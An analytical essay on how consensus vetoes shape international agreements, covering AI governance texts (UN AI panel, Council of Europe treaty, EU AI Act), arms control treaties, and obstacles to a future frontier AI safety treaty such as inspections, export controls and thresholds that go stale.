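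Nobody asked for a vote on that resolution, though the United States could have. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The United States objected half a year later, when the Assembly was about to appoint the panel's members. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members took no part, so the states in favour made up only about 61%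 of the membership.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it had reservations about the expert nominated by Russia, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions. The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so under a consensus rule Ukraine could have held up the entire panel over one member. The United States could also have held it up because it objected to the panel's existence. Because the Assembly decided by vote, the experts' three-year term began that day.

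The loss of American support is harder to measure than two votes. The panel can assess published research without anyone's permission. But many of the most advanced AI systems belong to American companies that have unpublished information about them, and the panel cannot make them share it. American support might have made voluntary cooperation easier. Guterres calls the panel a foundational step toward a global scientific understanding of AI, according to AP (2026). Its reports will show how much it can do without that support.

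In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, a subject missing from the REAIM text in A Coruña. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either voted against the resolution or abstained. Neither text limits how those states use AI in their nuclear forces.

### A choice written into the Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, completed the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The Council's Committee of Ministers can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. The United States, as an observer, had no vote on the text and could only withhold its signature.

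Early drafts of the Council of Europe's AI treaty applied the same rules to governments and companies. The American negotiators wanted the treaty to bind public bodies and let each state decide whether to extend it to the private sector. The European Commission wanted companies covered, as did many campaigners, who feared that the treaty would otherwise exempt the main developers of AI. The dispute lasted until the final round of talks in March 2024.

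The negotiators settled it by giving parties a choice in Article 3. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change that choice later.

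This is less than the duty the Commission wanted but somewhat more than a complete exemption. A state that takes the second route must still address private AI, and the other parties can read its declaration. But the word "appropriate" gives the state much discretion, and a conference of the parties, rather than a court, follows up the treaty. The convention also exempts activities that protect national security and excludes national defence altogether.

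The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the first day it could, along with the United Kingdom and the EU. But a state must also ratify the treaty to become a party, and the Biden administration left office less than five months after signing. The benefit of the concession on companies therefore depended on the next government, while the weaker wording applies to every party whether or not the United States ratifies.

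Supporters of the compromise can answer that a stricter treaty without the United States would have covered few of the leading developers. They could also hope that a later American government would choose the stronger option, which the treaty allows without new negotiation. Whether the compromise was a good bargain depends on how likely the United States is to ratify. In an invented example, the full duty on companies is worth 10 to the other parties, the optional version is worth 6, and American participation adds 8. The compromise is then worth more only if the chance of American ratification is above one half.

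### Three large states, one short of a blocking minority

The European Union adopted its AI Act under a rule that requires support from at least 55% of the Council's members (15 of 27 national governments), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament also had to approve the same text.

In 2023 the two institutions were negotiating over foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. By late October they were moving towards a compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models. In November, a month before the last round of talks, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, without penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising company in the field, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and feared that the rules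 would make it harder for these companies to compete with much larger American rivals.

France, Germany and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's population, so the other 24 members could reach only 53%, short of the 65% threshold. But the EU's treaties require a blocking minority to include at least four states, so that three large members cannot stop the rest on their own. The three therefore needed one more government, of any size, to vote with them.

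They won concessions without getting a fourth vote. Under the deal reached on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a level that few if any European models had reached. Most open-source models got lighter duties, and developers can use codes of practice to show that they comply.

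France kept asking for changes in January. But at the end of the month, after a dispute within its coalition, the German government announced that it would vote for the law. Without Germany, the remaining opponents had little chance of blocking it. On 2 February 2024, the ambassadors of all 27 members approved the text.

The final count does not show how much the three governments had disliked parts of the law three months earlier. The outcome fits Tim Caughley's argument for keeping a vote in reserve. Parliament's negotiators had also made clear that they would not accept a law without binding rules on these models, so even a fourth ally in the Council could have led to no law at all rather than a softer one. With European elections due in June 2024, a failure that winter could have pushed the negotiation into the next Parliament.

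### The price of an objection under each rule

| Rule | Text | Late or reluctant participants | What the others lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open signature | Paris declaration, 2025 | United States, United Kingdom | Two important signatories |
| Open signature | A Coruña document, 2026 | United States, China and others | Signatories; nothing on nuclear control |
| Open signature | Delhi declaration, 2026 | None among the main AI powers | Obligation: no concrete commitments |
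| Majority vote | Pact for the Future, 2024 | Russia and six others | Russia's support |
| Majority vote | UN scientific panel, 2026 | United States, Paraguay | American support |
| Treaty adopted without the objector's vote | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | United States | Obligation: a uniform duty on companies |
| Qualified majority | EU AI Act, 2024 | France, Germany, Italy | Some content |

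None of these objections stopped an agreement, but some changed the text. The United States obtained a choice that now applies to every party to the Council of Europe treaty, although it had no vote there, while Russia obtained nothing in the General Assembly, where it did have a vote. The formal rule mattered less than whether other governments believed the agreement would be worth much without the objector. A treaty on AI companies is worth much less without the country that has most of the leading ones, whereas few governments thought that the Pact for the Future depended on Russia.

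The states that voted against the UN panel have no duty to cooperate with it, but a government that loses a vote on an EU law must still apply it, and the EU's court can fine it if it does not. In Maggi and Morelli's terms, EU members have so much future cooperation to lose that they usually obey. No worldwide body has comparable power over its members, so a majority there can adopt a similar text but cannot expect the same compliance.

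The comparison has a serious weakness because governments choose the decision rule with the subject in mind. They allow open signature and easy majorities mostly for non-binding texts, which states have less reason to fight over. All five of the texts adopted by open signature or a UN vote were non-binding. If the CCW had switched to voting in November 2026, Russia and the United States might have fought much harder over the wording, or left.

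The EU's AI Act shows one way to put duties on companies whose government has not agreed to them. It applies to any developer that offers a model on the European market, including American ones, although the US government took no part in adopting it. This works because the EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers, but a company that finds the rules too burdensome can still keep its model out of Europe.

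## Fallback options when consensus fails

Negotiators who expect a late objection can prepare fallbacks ranging from softening a verb to writing the treaty in another forum. Options close to consensus mostly weaken the text, while abandoning consensus tends to lose participants. As the earlier example of a blocker and a smaller deal showed, a fallback changes an objector's mind only if the other parties would gain by using it.

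### Softer wording and extra time

The smallest change is to keep the consensus rule and revise the text. The chair finds out which phrase the objector cannot accept, proposes a softer one and asks the meeting again. Supporters need to agree beforehand which words they could give up and in what order, because there is little time to consult ministries on the last night. In Geneva in November 2026, "elaborate" replaced "negotiate". The two-year timetable also fell between the single year that campaigners wanted and the five years of talks on optional guidelines that the United States proposed, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

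The drawback is a weaker obligation that may last for decades. In 2003 the CCW parties adopted their most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left after wars. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, calls it fairly weak because the duty to clear the munitions falls on the country where they lie, not on the army that fired them.

A meeting can also adopt what is ready and finish the rest later. At the CCW's first review conference, in Vienna, the parties adopted a ban on blinding laser weapons by consensus on 13 October 1995, but they had not finished revising the rules on landmines. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Review Conference* records that they agreed the same day to resume that work for a week in January 1996 and two weeks that spring. This worked only because nobody insisted that the laser and landmine rules be adopted together.

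The conference that wrote the CCW ran out of time in September 1979. The delegates asked for up to four more weeks in 1980, on the understanding that nobody would reopen settled points or hold another general debate. They confirmed this understanding when the second session opened, according to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980). Without such an understanding, a government can use the extra time to withdraw its concessions, as the Reagan administration did over the law of the sea, or to recruit allies, as opponents of the shipping framework did.

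Extending the talks requires money, interpreters and a mandate that does not expire in the meantime. An extension helps more when delegates have run out of time than when they disagree about what they want. The resumed landmine talks of 1996 produced tighter restrictions but no ban, and governments that wanted a ban soon began working on one outside those talks.

### Opt-outs and frameworks

An opt-out lets a government join an agreement without accepting all its duties. The drafters have to decide early which parts can stand alone and how much a government must accept to count as a member. Under Article 4 of the CCW, a government that joins must accept at least two of the protocols and may refuse the rest. (ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005) prints the full text.) In January 2021, 115 of the convention's 125 parties had accepted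 the protocol on incendiary weapons, 109 the one on blinding lasers and 96 the one on unexploded munitions, according to Rosert.

As a result, states have different obligations. Under Article 7, if one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it must still apply it among themselves, but they may have no duties under it towards that side. An opt-out also reduces the pressure on hesitant governments, which can claim membership while avoiding the rules that would constrain them most.

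A framework treaty postpones the hardest rules for everyone. Governments first adopt general duties, regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols, and negotiate the details later. In March 1985 they adopted a convention on the ozone layer that committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In 1987 governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in the chemicals responsible. The convention had given them a forum for negotiating when the evidence became more alarming.

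The CCW shows how postponed subjects can disappear. In 1980, delegates ran out of time to discuss fuel-air explosives, anti-personnel fragmentation weapons and flechettes (small metal darts). Many delegates expected to take these up "in due time" through the new treaty's follow-up procedure, but no later protocol restricts their use. A framework saves the parts that governments already accept, but if each protocol needs consensus, an objector can wait and block the rules it opposes.

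For that reason, supporters who accept a framework should try to agree on the decision rule for its protocols at the same time. They have the most leverage before the framework exists, when the hesitant governments still want something from them. Once it is in force, any government that likes the consensus rule can block any change to it.

### Taking note in Copenhagen

A meeting that cannot adopt a text can "take note" of it, which records that the text exists without approving it. The 1980 weapons conference did this with six draft resolutions and a proposal for a consultative committee of experts. The Copenhagen climate conference did it with its main result.

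The Copenhagen conference of December 2009, like all UN climate talks, had no agreed voting rule. On the last day, leaders of about two dozen countries worked on a short accord, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa reached the decisive deal. The accord recognised the aim of keeping warming below 2°C, promised money to poorer countries and invited each government to submit its own emissions plan.

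At about 3 a.m. on 19 December, the Danish prime minister, who was presiding, presented the accord to the full conference. Most delegations had not helped write it, and he gave them an hour to consider it. Several countries objected, including Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Nicaragua, Cuba and Sudan, some to the content and some to the way a small group had settled it. After hours of argument, the conference took note of the accord.

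Governments that supported the accord could then associate themselves with it by writing to the climate secretariat, and about 140 did so. In effect, the conference had turned a failed collective decision into a text that any government could sign. This worked because the accord included blank tables for national pledges, due by 31 January 2010, so governments could act on it without another meeting. But the accord had no formal standing in the UN talks, and the conference had not made the decision needed to set up the new climate fund that the accord described.

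### A chair who overruled an objection

The next climate conference, in Cancún in December 2010, turned much of the accord into formal decisions. Bolivia objected again, arguing that the text was too weak to prevent dangerous warming. The conference president, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one delegation a veto. She noted Bolivia's objection for the record and declared the decisions adopted.

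At the 2010 Cancún climate conference, the conference president, Patricia Espinosa, ruled that there was consensus even though Bolivia had formally objected. By the definition of consensus that most UN bodies use, she was wrong. Bolivia threatened to go to the International Court of Justice but never brought a case. The other governments tolerated her ruling for reasons that would not apply at every conference.

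Bolivia objected alone, because the governments that had objected with it in Copenhagen now accepted the outcome. Espinosa had spent much of the conference assuring delegates that there was no secret text, and she gave them time to read the final drafts. The delegates applauded her at length before the decisive session. Many also feared that a second failure would end the UN climate talks.

The decisions also required little of Bolivia. They created no new treaty, and they would still be useful to other countries if Bolivia, which produced well under 1% of global emissions, ignored them. Bolivia wanted more ambitious rules, so the decisions did not impose a burden it had refused.

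The same method had worse consequences when a chair used it against a stronger government. At the Doha climate conference in 2012, the president declared decisions adopted despite objections from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, which stood to lose valuable emission allowances. At the next session, in Bonn in June 2013, the three countries demanded a discussion of decision-making procedures and blocked the agenda of one of the two standing committees, so that committee did no substantive work for two weeks.

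The president of the Arms Trade Treaty conference had declined to take this route three months earlier. The General Assembly had told his conference to decide by consensus, and supporters could get a vote in the Assembly within days. Espinosa had no agreed rule to break and no other body to send the text to. If a CCW chair overruled Russia, Russia could use the next meeting's agenda to retaliate, as it has already done over observers.

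### Taking a blocked text to the General Assembly

If a body that needs consensus cannot adopt a finished text, the text's supporters can take it to a body that votes. The General Assembly's 1978 disarmament session explicitly required the negotiating committee in Geneva, now the Conference on Disarmament, to work by consensus (UNODA, 2026).

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Geneva conference from 1994 to 1996. In August 1996 India refused to accept the text and stopped the conference from sending it to the UN General Assembly. India objected that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by a fixed date, and that the treaty could not take effect unless India joined. To get around the block, Belgium submitted the text as its own paper, and Australia put an identical text before the Assembly.

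The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions. Adoption required a complete text, a government willing to sponsor it and a majority that would refuse amendments, since any change could have reopened two years of bargaining.

Nearly 180 states have ratified the test ban, including France and the United Kingdom, but it is not in force. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The treaty may still have had some effect. It has a worldwide monitoring network, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea announced any nuclear explosions. But Russia and the United States had stopped testing before the Assembly voted, so the treaty cannot be the only reason testing became rare.

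The first Arms Trade Treaty conference, held over four weeks in July 2012, ended without agreement after the United States asked for more time on the last day and Russia and several others agreed. The UN General Assembly then called a second conference for March 2013 and instructed the conference's president to report back as soon as it ended. Supporters therefore already had a place on the Assembly's calendar when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected on the last day of the second conference.

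On 2 April 2013 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The same three governments voted against, and Russia, China and India were among those that abstained. The treaty came into force on 24 December 2014 and has more than 110 parties. France, Germany and the United Kingdom joined early, and China followed in 2020. The United States signed in 2013, but President Trump announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. Russia and India have not signed.

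The eight months between the two conferences gave supporters time to win over one important government, the United States, which had wanted changes and voted for the treaty in April. The April vote also let supporters bypass three governments that would probably have kept objecting. If they had gone straight to a vote in July 2012, they might have lost American support without gaining anything else.

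A vote at the end changes who can block a treaty, but it does not remove the concessions that objectors won while they had a veto. Negotiators had written both treaties to win consensus, so the texts already contained such concessions when they went to a vote. The arms treaty's rules on ammunition, for example, are weaker than its rules on weapons, partly because the United States resisted stricter ones.

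### Leaving the forum

Some governments have instead written a new treaty with whoever was willing to join. After the November 2026 conference, some observers and former military officers urged states to prepare for that option, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments had twice before gone outside the CCW to do this.

In October 1996, five months after the resumed CCW talks had failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Austria prepared a draft, and a series of meetings led to a final conference in Oslo in September 1997. The United States asked to exempt mines in Korea and delay some of the obligations. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew but could not block the treaty. The conference adopted it without a vote, and 122 states signed it that December.

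The cluster munition treaty followed a similar path. These weapons scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some fail to explode until a civilian touches them. When the CCW could not agree to negotiate a ban in 2006, Norway started a separate process. *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Dublin Diplomatic Conference, 2008) records that governments met in Lima in May 2007, Vienna in December and Wellington in February 2008, before the final conference opened in Dublin that May. To take part fully in Dublin, a government had to endorse the Wellington declaration, which supported a binding ban and accepted an existing draft as a basis for negotiation, and this requirement kept determined opponents out of the decision.

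Rosert notes that both processes aimed for consensus but allowed a majority vote if it failed. Their sponsors also paid for the conferences, set an early deadline and worked closely with campaigners. The sponsors still made concessions. The cluster munition treaty lets members fight alongside allies that still use the weapons, which mattered to NATO governments. It also exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition can detect and engage a single target and meets other conditions.

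States that negotiate stronger rules elsewhere can also block a weaker deal in the original forum. The United States, Russia and other producers later supported a CCW protocol that would have banned older cluster munitions and allowed newer ones. In November 2011 about 50 governments, led by members of the stricter Dublin treaty, used the consensus rule to block it because they feared it would make the newer weapons respectable.

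Advocates argue that both treaties changed conduct even among governments that did not join. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* cites them as proof that states can successfully ban unacceptable weapons, although it does not examine non-members separately. Some evidence supports the claim. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly ended, and the United States hardly used them after 1991. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013.

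But the United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, before the treaty, and casualties also depend on how many wars are under way. Some of the change in behaviour probably came from the public campaign that produced the treaty. To separate the treaty's effect from the campaign's, a researcher would need to show that non-members changed more after 1997 than their earlier policies predicted.

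The main objection to the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions is that the states with the greatest military use for these weapons stayed out. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan belong to neither treaty. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the mine ban treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland then left the mine ban treaty because they feared Russia.

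The record suggests that a treaty joined only by willing states can make a weapon embarrassing to sell or use in peacetime and in minor wars, but does much less to restrain a government that thinks it needs the weapon to survive or to win. Mines and cluster munitions also leave visible evidence, whereas an investigator cannot tell from a bomb crater whether a person or a computer selected the target. Campaigners would therefore find it harder to shame a government that secretly used an autonomous weapon.

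Rosert gives another reason for staying. Opponents of a ban may gradually change their behaviour if they keep hearing the arguments for it, which they would not if supporters met separately. The effect is plausible, but 13 years of talks in Geneva did not persuade Russia or the United States to accept binding rules on autonomous weapons.

### Calling a conference under Article 8

Governments could also bypass a veto on starting negotiations without leaving the CCW. Article 8 allows them to call a special conference on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route if the November conference could not agree to negotiate.

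Any party can begin by sending a written proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records as its depositary. The Secretary-General circulates the proposal and asks every party whether to hold a conference. If a majority (at least 65 of the 128) agrees, the Secretary-General must promptly call the conference and invite all states, including those outside the CCW.

Article 8 sets no deadline for replies. Silence counts as support under the consensus rule, but presumably not under Article 8, since a majority has to agree. The sponsors would have to collect 65 positive answers, ideally before sending the proposal.

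Supporters could probably get enough parties to back a conference. By early September 2026, seventy parties had said they were ready to negotiate. In October, all but 30 of the UN's 193 members voted for the resolution on negotiations, so even if all 30 were CCW parties, about 95 other parties must have supported it. But some of these may not want to back a conference that the United States and Russia oppose, or may prefer to wait until the expert group's mandate ends in 2028, though the treaty allows a party to make its proposal "at any time".

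The article applies to "other categories of conventional weapons" that the existing protocols do not cover. Opponents could argue that the conference's subject does not qualify because autonomy is a feature of many weapons and not a category of its own. The sponsors could point to the expert group's agreed description of autonomous weapons, which is a good answer.

Adopting a protocol is a more serious problem, because the conference would have to do so "in the same manner as this Convention", the phrase behind the CCW's usual practice of consensus. If the phrase requires consensus, a majority can open the negotiations, but one government can still block the result. The conference may also face more potential objectors, because the article provides for the "full participation" of every state represented there. North Korea, for example, could attend and object without being a CCW party.

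The United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure* (1979) for the conference that wrote the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) contain no rule on how many states must support a decision. Rosert explains that the delegates did not vote on the convention in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. She reports that the UN's legal office advised in 1995 that this failure to agree had not created a rule for later conferences, which could choose another procedure.

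Supporters of voting can therefore argue that the "manner" of 1980 was simply that the conference chose its own procedure. The general law of treaties also lets two-thirds of the states present and voting at an international conference adopt a text, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

Opponents have the stronger argument from practice. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records the president's statement at the 2001 review conference that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had taken no decisions by vote. The parties had agreed on that statement in advance as part of adopting their rules. It describes past practice and does not forbid voting, but governments that have followed the practice since 1980 would find it hard to call it accidental. Opponents could also argue that Article 8 overrides the general default.

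The sponsors would have to settle this question on the first day, when they adopted the conference's rules. Rosert recommends a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions and thinks a majority of the parties could make the change, because it is a procedural decision. She bases this on a quorum rule, but in the 1979 rules the quorum is the number of states that must be present, not the number that must agree, so that rule alone does not show that a majority could make the change.

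A determined president might rule that a majority can adopt the rules. If the conference copied the 1979 procedure, the ruling would stand unless the conference overruled it. Opponents who insisted that every decision needs consensus would then need consensus to overrule the president. This is a literal reading of the rules, and a losing government might walk out or deny that the resulting text was a valid CCW protocol. The supporters would then have a legal dispute as well as a treaty without the major powers, which they could have had by leaving the forum.

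No government has tried this route. The first three protocols came with the convention in 1980, the fourth came from a review conference, and the fifth came from an ordinary meeting of the parties. The conference could still be useful under the consensus rule, because it would have to negotiate a protocol rather than discuss "elements" or "possible measures". If one state blocked the finished text, supporters could take it to the General Assembly as a separate treaty, as supporters of the test ban did.

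### Vetoes after adoption

After states adopt a treaty, enough of them must ratify it before it enters into force. The treaty specifies how many must do so, and sometimes which ones. If it names particular states, each of them gains a new veto, since it can block the treaty by not ratifying.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force |
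| Landmine ban, 1997 | Any 40 states | In force in 1999 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions | In force in 2005 |
| Cluster munition ban, 2008 | Any 30 states | In force in 2010 |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Any 50 states | In force in 2014 |
| New CCW protocol | Any 20 states | None since the protocol of 2003 |

The test ban can take effect only after ratification by all 44 states that took part in the Geneva conference's work and had nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and the United Kingdom were among the governments that wanted to make sure India, Pakistan and Israel would join. The condition gave India one of its reasons for objecting to the text. The Assembly's vote got around India's objection in 1996, but nine of the 44 states, including India, have not ratified the treaty or, in Russia's case,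 no longer count as having done so. Each of the nine prevents it from taking effect.

When many of the states a treaty needs have not ratified it, each has less reason to do so. A government that ratified the test ban today would face criticism at home, and the treaty still would not enter into force until the others ratified. The last holdout would face much more pressure, but no government expects to be in that position soon.

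A threshold based on shares can give a country a veto without naming it. Kyoto could take effect only after ratification by industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had about 36% and Russia about 17%, so neither could block the protocol alone. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the remaining countries could reach only about 47% without Russia, which gave Russia a veto. Russia delayed until it had gained European support for joining the World Trade Organization. It ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect three months later.

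Drafters can check for this problem by subtracting the shares of the largest likely holdouts. If they want the treaty to take effect even if any two countries stay out, the threshold cannot exceed the combined share of all but the two largest. For Kyoto, that would have meant a threshold of about 46%, but without the two largest emitters the treaty would have covered less than half of the relevant emissions.

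A low threshold for entry into force avoids the veto but does not satisfy governments that fear being the only ones to accept limits. The Arms Trade Treaty took effect within two years because ratification by any 50 states was enough, whether or not they were major arms exporters. Governments that compete over a weapon usually want a guarantee that their rivals will accept the same rules, and a treaty can give them one by naming those rivals and requiring them to ratify before it takes effect.

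The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean combined the two approaches. It would enter into force only after every state in the region had ratified it and outside powers had accepted related protocols, but each state could waive these conditions for itself. Most did, and the treaty applied among them within a few years, although Argentina, Brazil and Chile did not fully apply it until 1994. Such a waiver lets willing governments go first without being subject to a veto, while governments that will not move without their rivals can keep the condition and be covered only when those rivals join.

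## Risks to the final stage of an AI safety agreement

All these fallbacks start from a text that is nearly ready for adoption, but governments have not opened negotiations on a binding global agreement on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time). *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) described a binding agreement among the major powers as still out of sight. The evidence on how such talks might end consists of draft treaties, official statements and forecasts, which can show where a government would have a reason to object but not how likely it is to do so.

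### What the drafts would require

One of the most detailed draft agreements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards such systems, perhaps for decades. The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. It would also restrict research on better training methods. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities.

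The United States and China would lead the agreement, but its limits would have to apply in every other country too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by majority, so each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues want few governments in charge so that the agreement can change quickly.

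Members of the agreement would use export controls on AI chips and then sanctions against most states that refused to join, and could go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Nobody could put the same pressure on the United States or China. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to accept a halt, so they suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding the full restrictions later.

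*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposes a worldwide moratorium based on a limit on computing power. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) instead proposes a framework treaty. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is also a framework convention, and it needs only five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members. A safety treaty with the same rule could take effect without any country that trains frontier models. If it instead required ratification by the United States and China, each would have the kind of veto that has kept the nuclear test ban treaty out of force.

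### Governments that the others need

Under any decision rule, a safety agreement would achieve little without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. It would also need the governments of places that are essential to chip production. Scher and colleagues' plan for tracking new chips relies on there being few suppliers. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company sells. The Netherlands can sign a treaty, but China claims Taiwan as its territory and opposes its participation in international bodies as a state. Delegates would have to bring Taiwan's factories under the agreement without settling Taiwan's status. A government that wanted the talks to fail could raise the question of Taiwan's status on the last day, and the chair would find it hard to call it irrelevant.

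### Inspections and military exemptions

Disputes about inspection tend to come late, partly because governments cannot decide what inspectors may see until they know what the treaty limits. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT in August 1967, they left the article on inspections blank and did not fill it until January. In the nuclear test ban talks, negotiators agreed only in the last weeks that an on-site inspection would need approval from 30 of the treaty council's 51 members.

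AI inspections would be intrusive. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would need continuous physical access to chips at first, because methods of checking them remotely are at an early stage. They accept that this access could leak sensitive information. They also expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

Even a small share of hidden chips would matter. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, and inspectors find 99% of them. The remaining 100,000, if someone could connect them efficiently, would complete a run of 10^24 operations in less than three hours. A government could therefore accept the limits in principle for years and refuse at the end because it did not trust the chip count.

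Military exemptions have become routine in AI agreements, including the Paris declaration and the Council of Europe's treaty. A late request for the same exemption in a safety agreement would therefore seem ordinary, but the exemption would do much more damage there. A military data centre with 10,000 of the chips in the example could finish a banned training run in just over a day, and defence ministry ownership would not make the model safer. A company might also escape the limits by working under a defence contract.

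Negotiators could offer a narrower exemption that let armed forces use existing models in secret but not train new ones above the limit. However, inspectors would still have to visit the data centre to check that they weren't training such models, and defence ministries would probably object to any visit.

### Chip exports, trade and companies

The United States and China already discuss AI inside a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese Commerce Ministry as saying that the two countries' first AI dialogue took place in September under their economic and trade consultation mechanism.

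Linking an AI agreement to trade could save it, since a government might accept unwelcome limits on AI in return for lower tariffs. But a trade dispute could then block the agreement even if its AI terms haven't changed. If a government gains 5 units of benefit from the trade concessions and loses 2 from the AI limits, it would sign for the net gain of 3. If new export controls then reduced the benefit of the deal by 4, it would refuse.

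Such a quarrel broke out in November 2026. On the 16th, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Washington announced measures to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would expire later that month. The trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027. The leaders still met, but they had no binding AI text to sign. If they had, either side could have refused to sign until it got its way on chips or minerals.

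Export controls would also be hard to keep out of a safety agreement, because Scher and colleagues make them a main tool against states that don't join. China would probably want American chip restrictions eased if it joined, but US officials regard their lead as protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that "we must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

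Companies have a strong reason to lobby late, once a draft shows which of them would lose money. France and Germany opposed the EU's foundation-model rules late in the talks out of concern for their own companies. A ban above 10^24 operations would cost developers far more than those rules. Trump told a reporter after the APEC summit that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. A company that can put a dollar figure on its losses has an argument that this president takes seriously. But there has been no frontier AI treaty to lobby against, so any estimate of how strong such lobbying would be is a guess based on domestic and European laws.

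### Thresholds that go stale

An AI treaty also needs numerical thresholds to define which systems it covers, and AI progress during the talks can make those thresholds obsolete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length doubles roughly every four months.

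In November 2026, the CCW gave its expert group a two-year mandate. At one doubling every four months, the length of tasks that AI models can do would grow 64-fold in that time. Models that could do one-hour tasks when the talks opened would be able to do 64-hour tasks, or eight working days of work, when the talks closed.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a much faster rate since 2024 than since 2019. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute calculated a rate for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

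| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019–2025 | About 7 months | 11 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% success | 4.2 months | 52 times |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | 64 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | Nearly 300 times |

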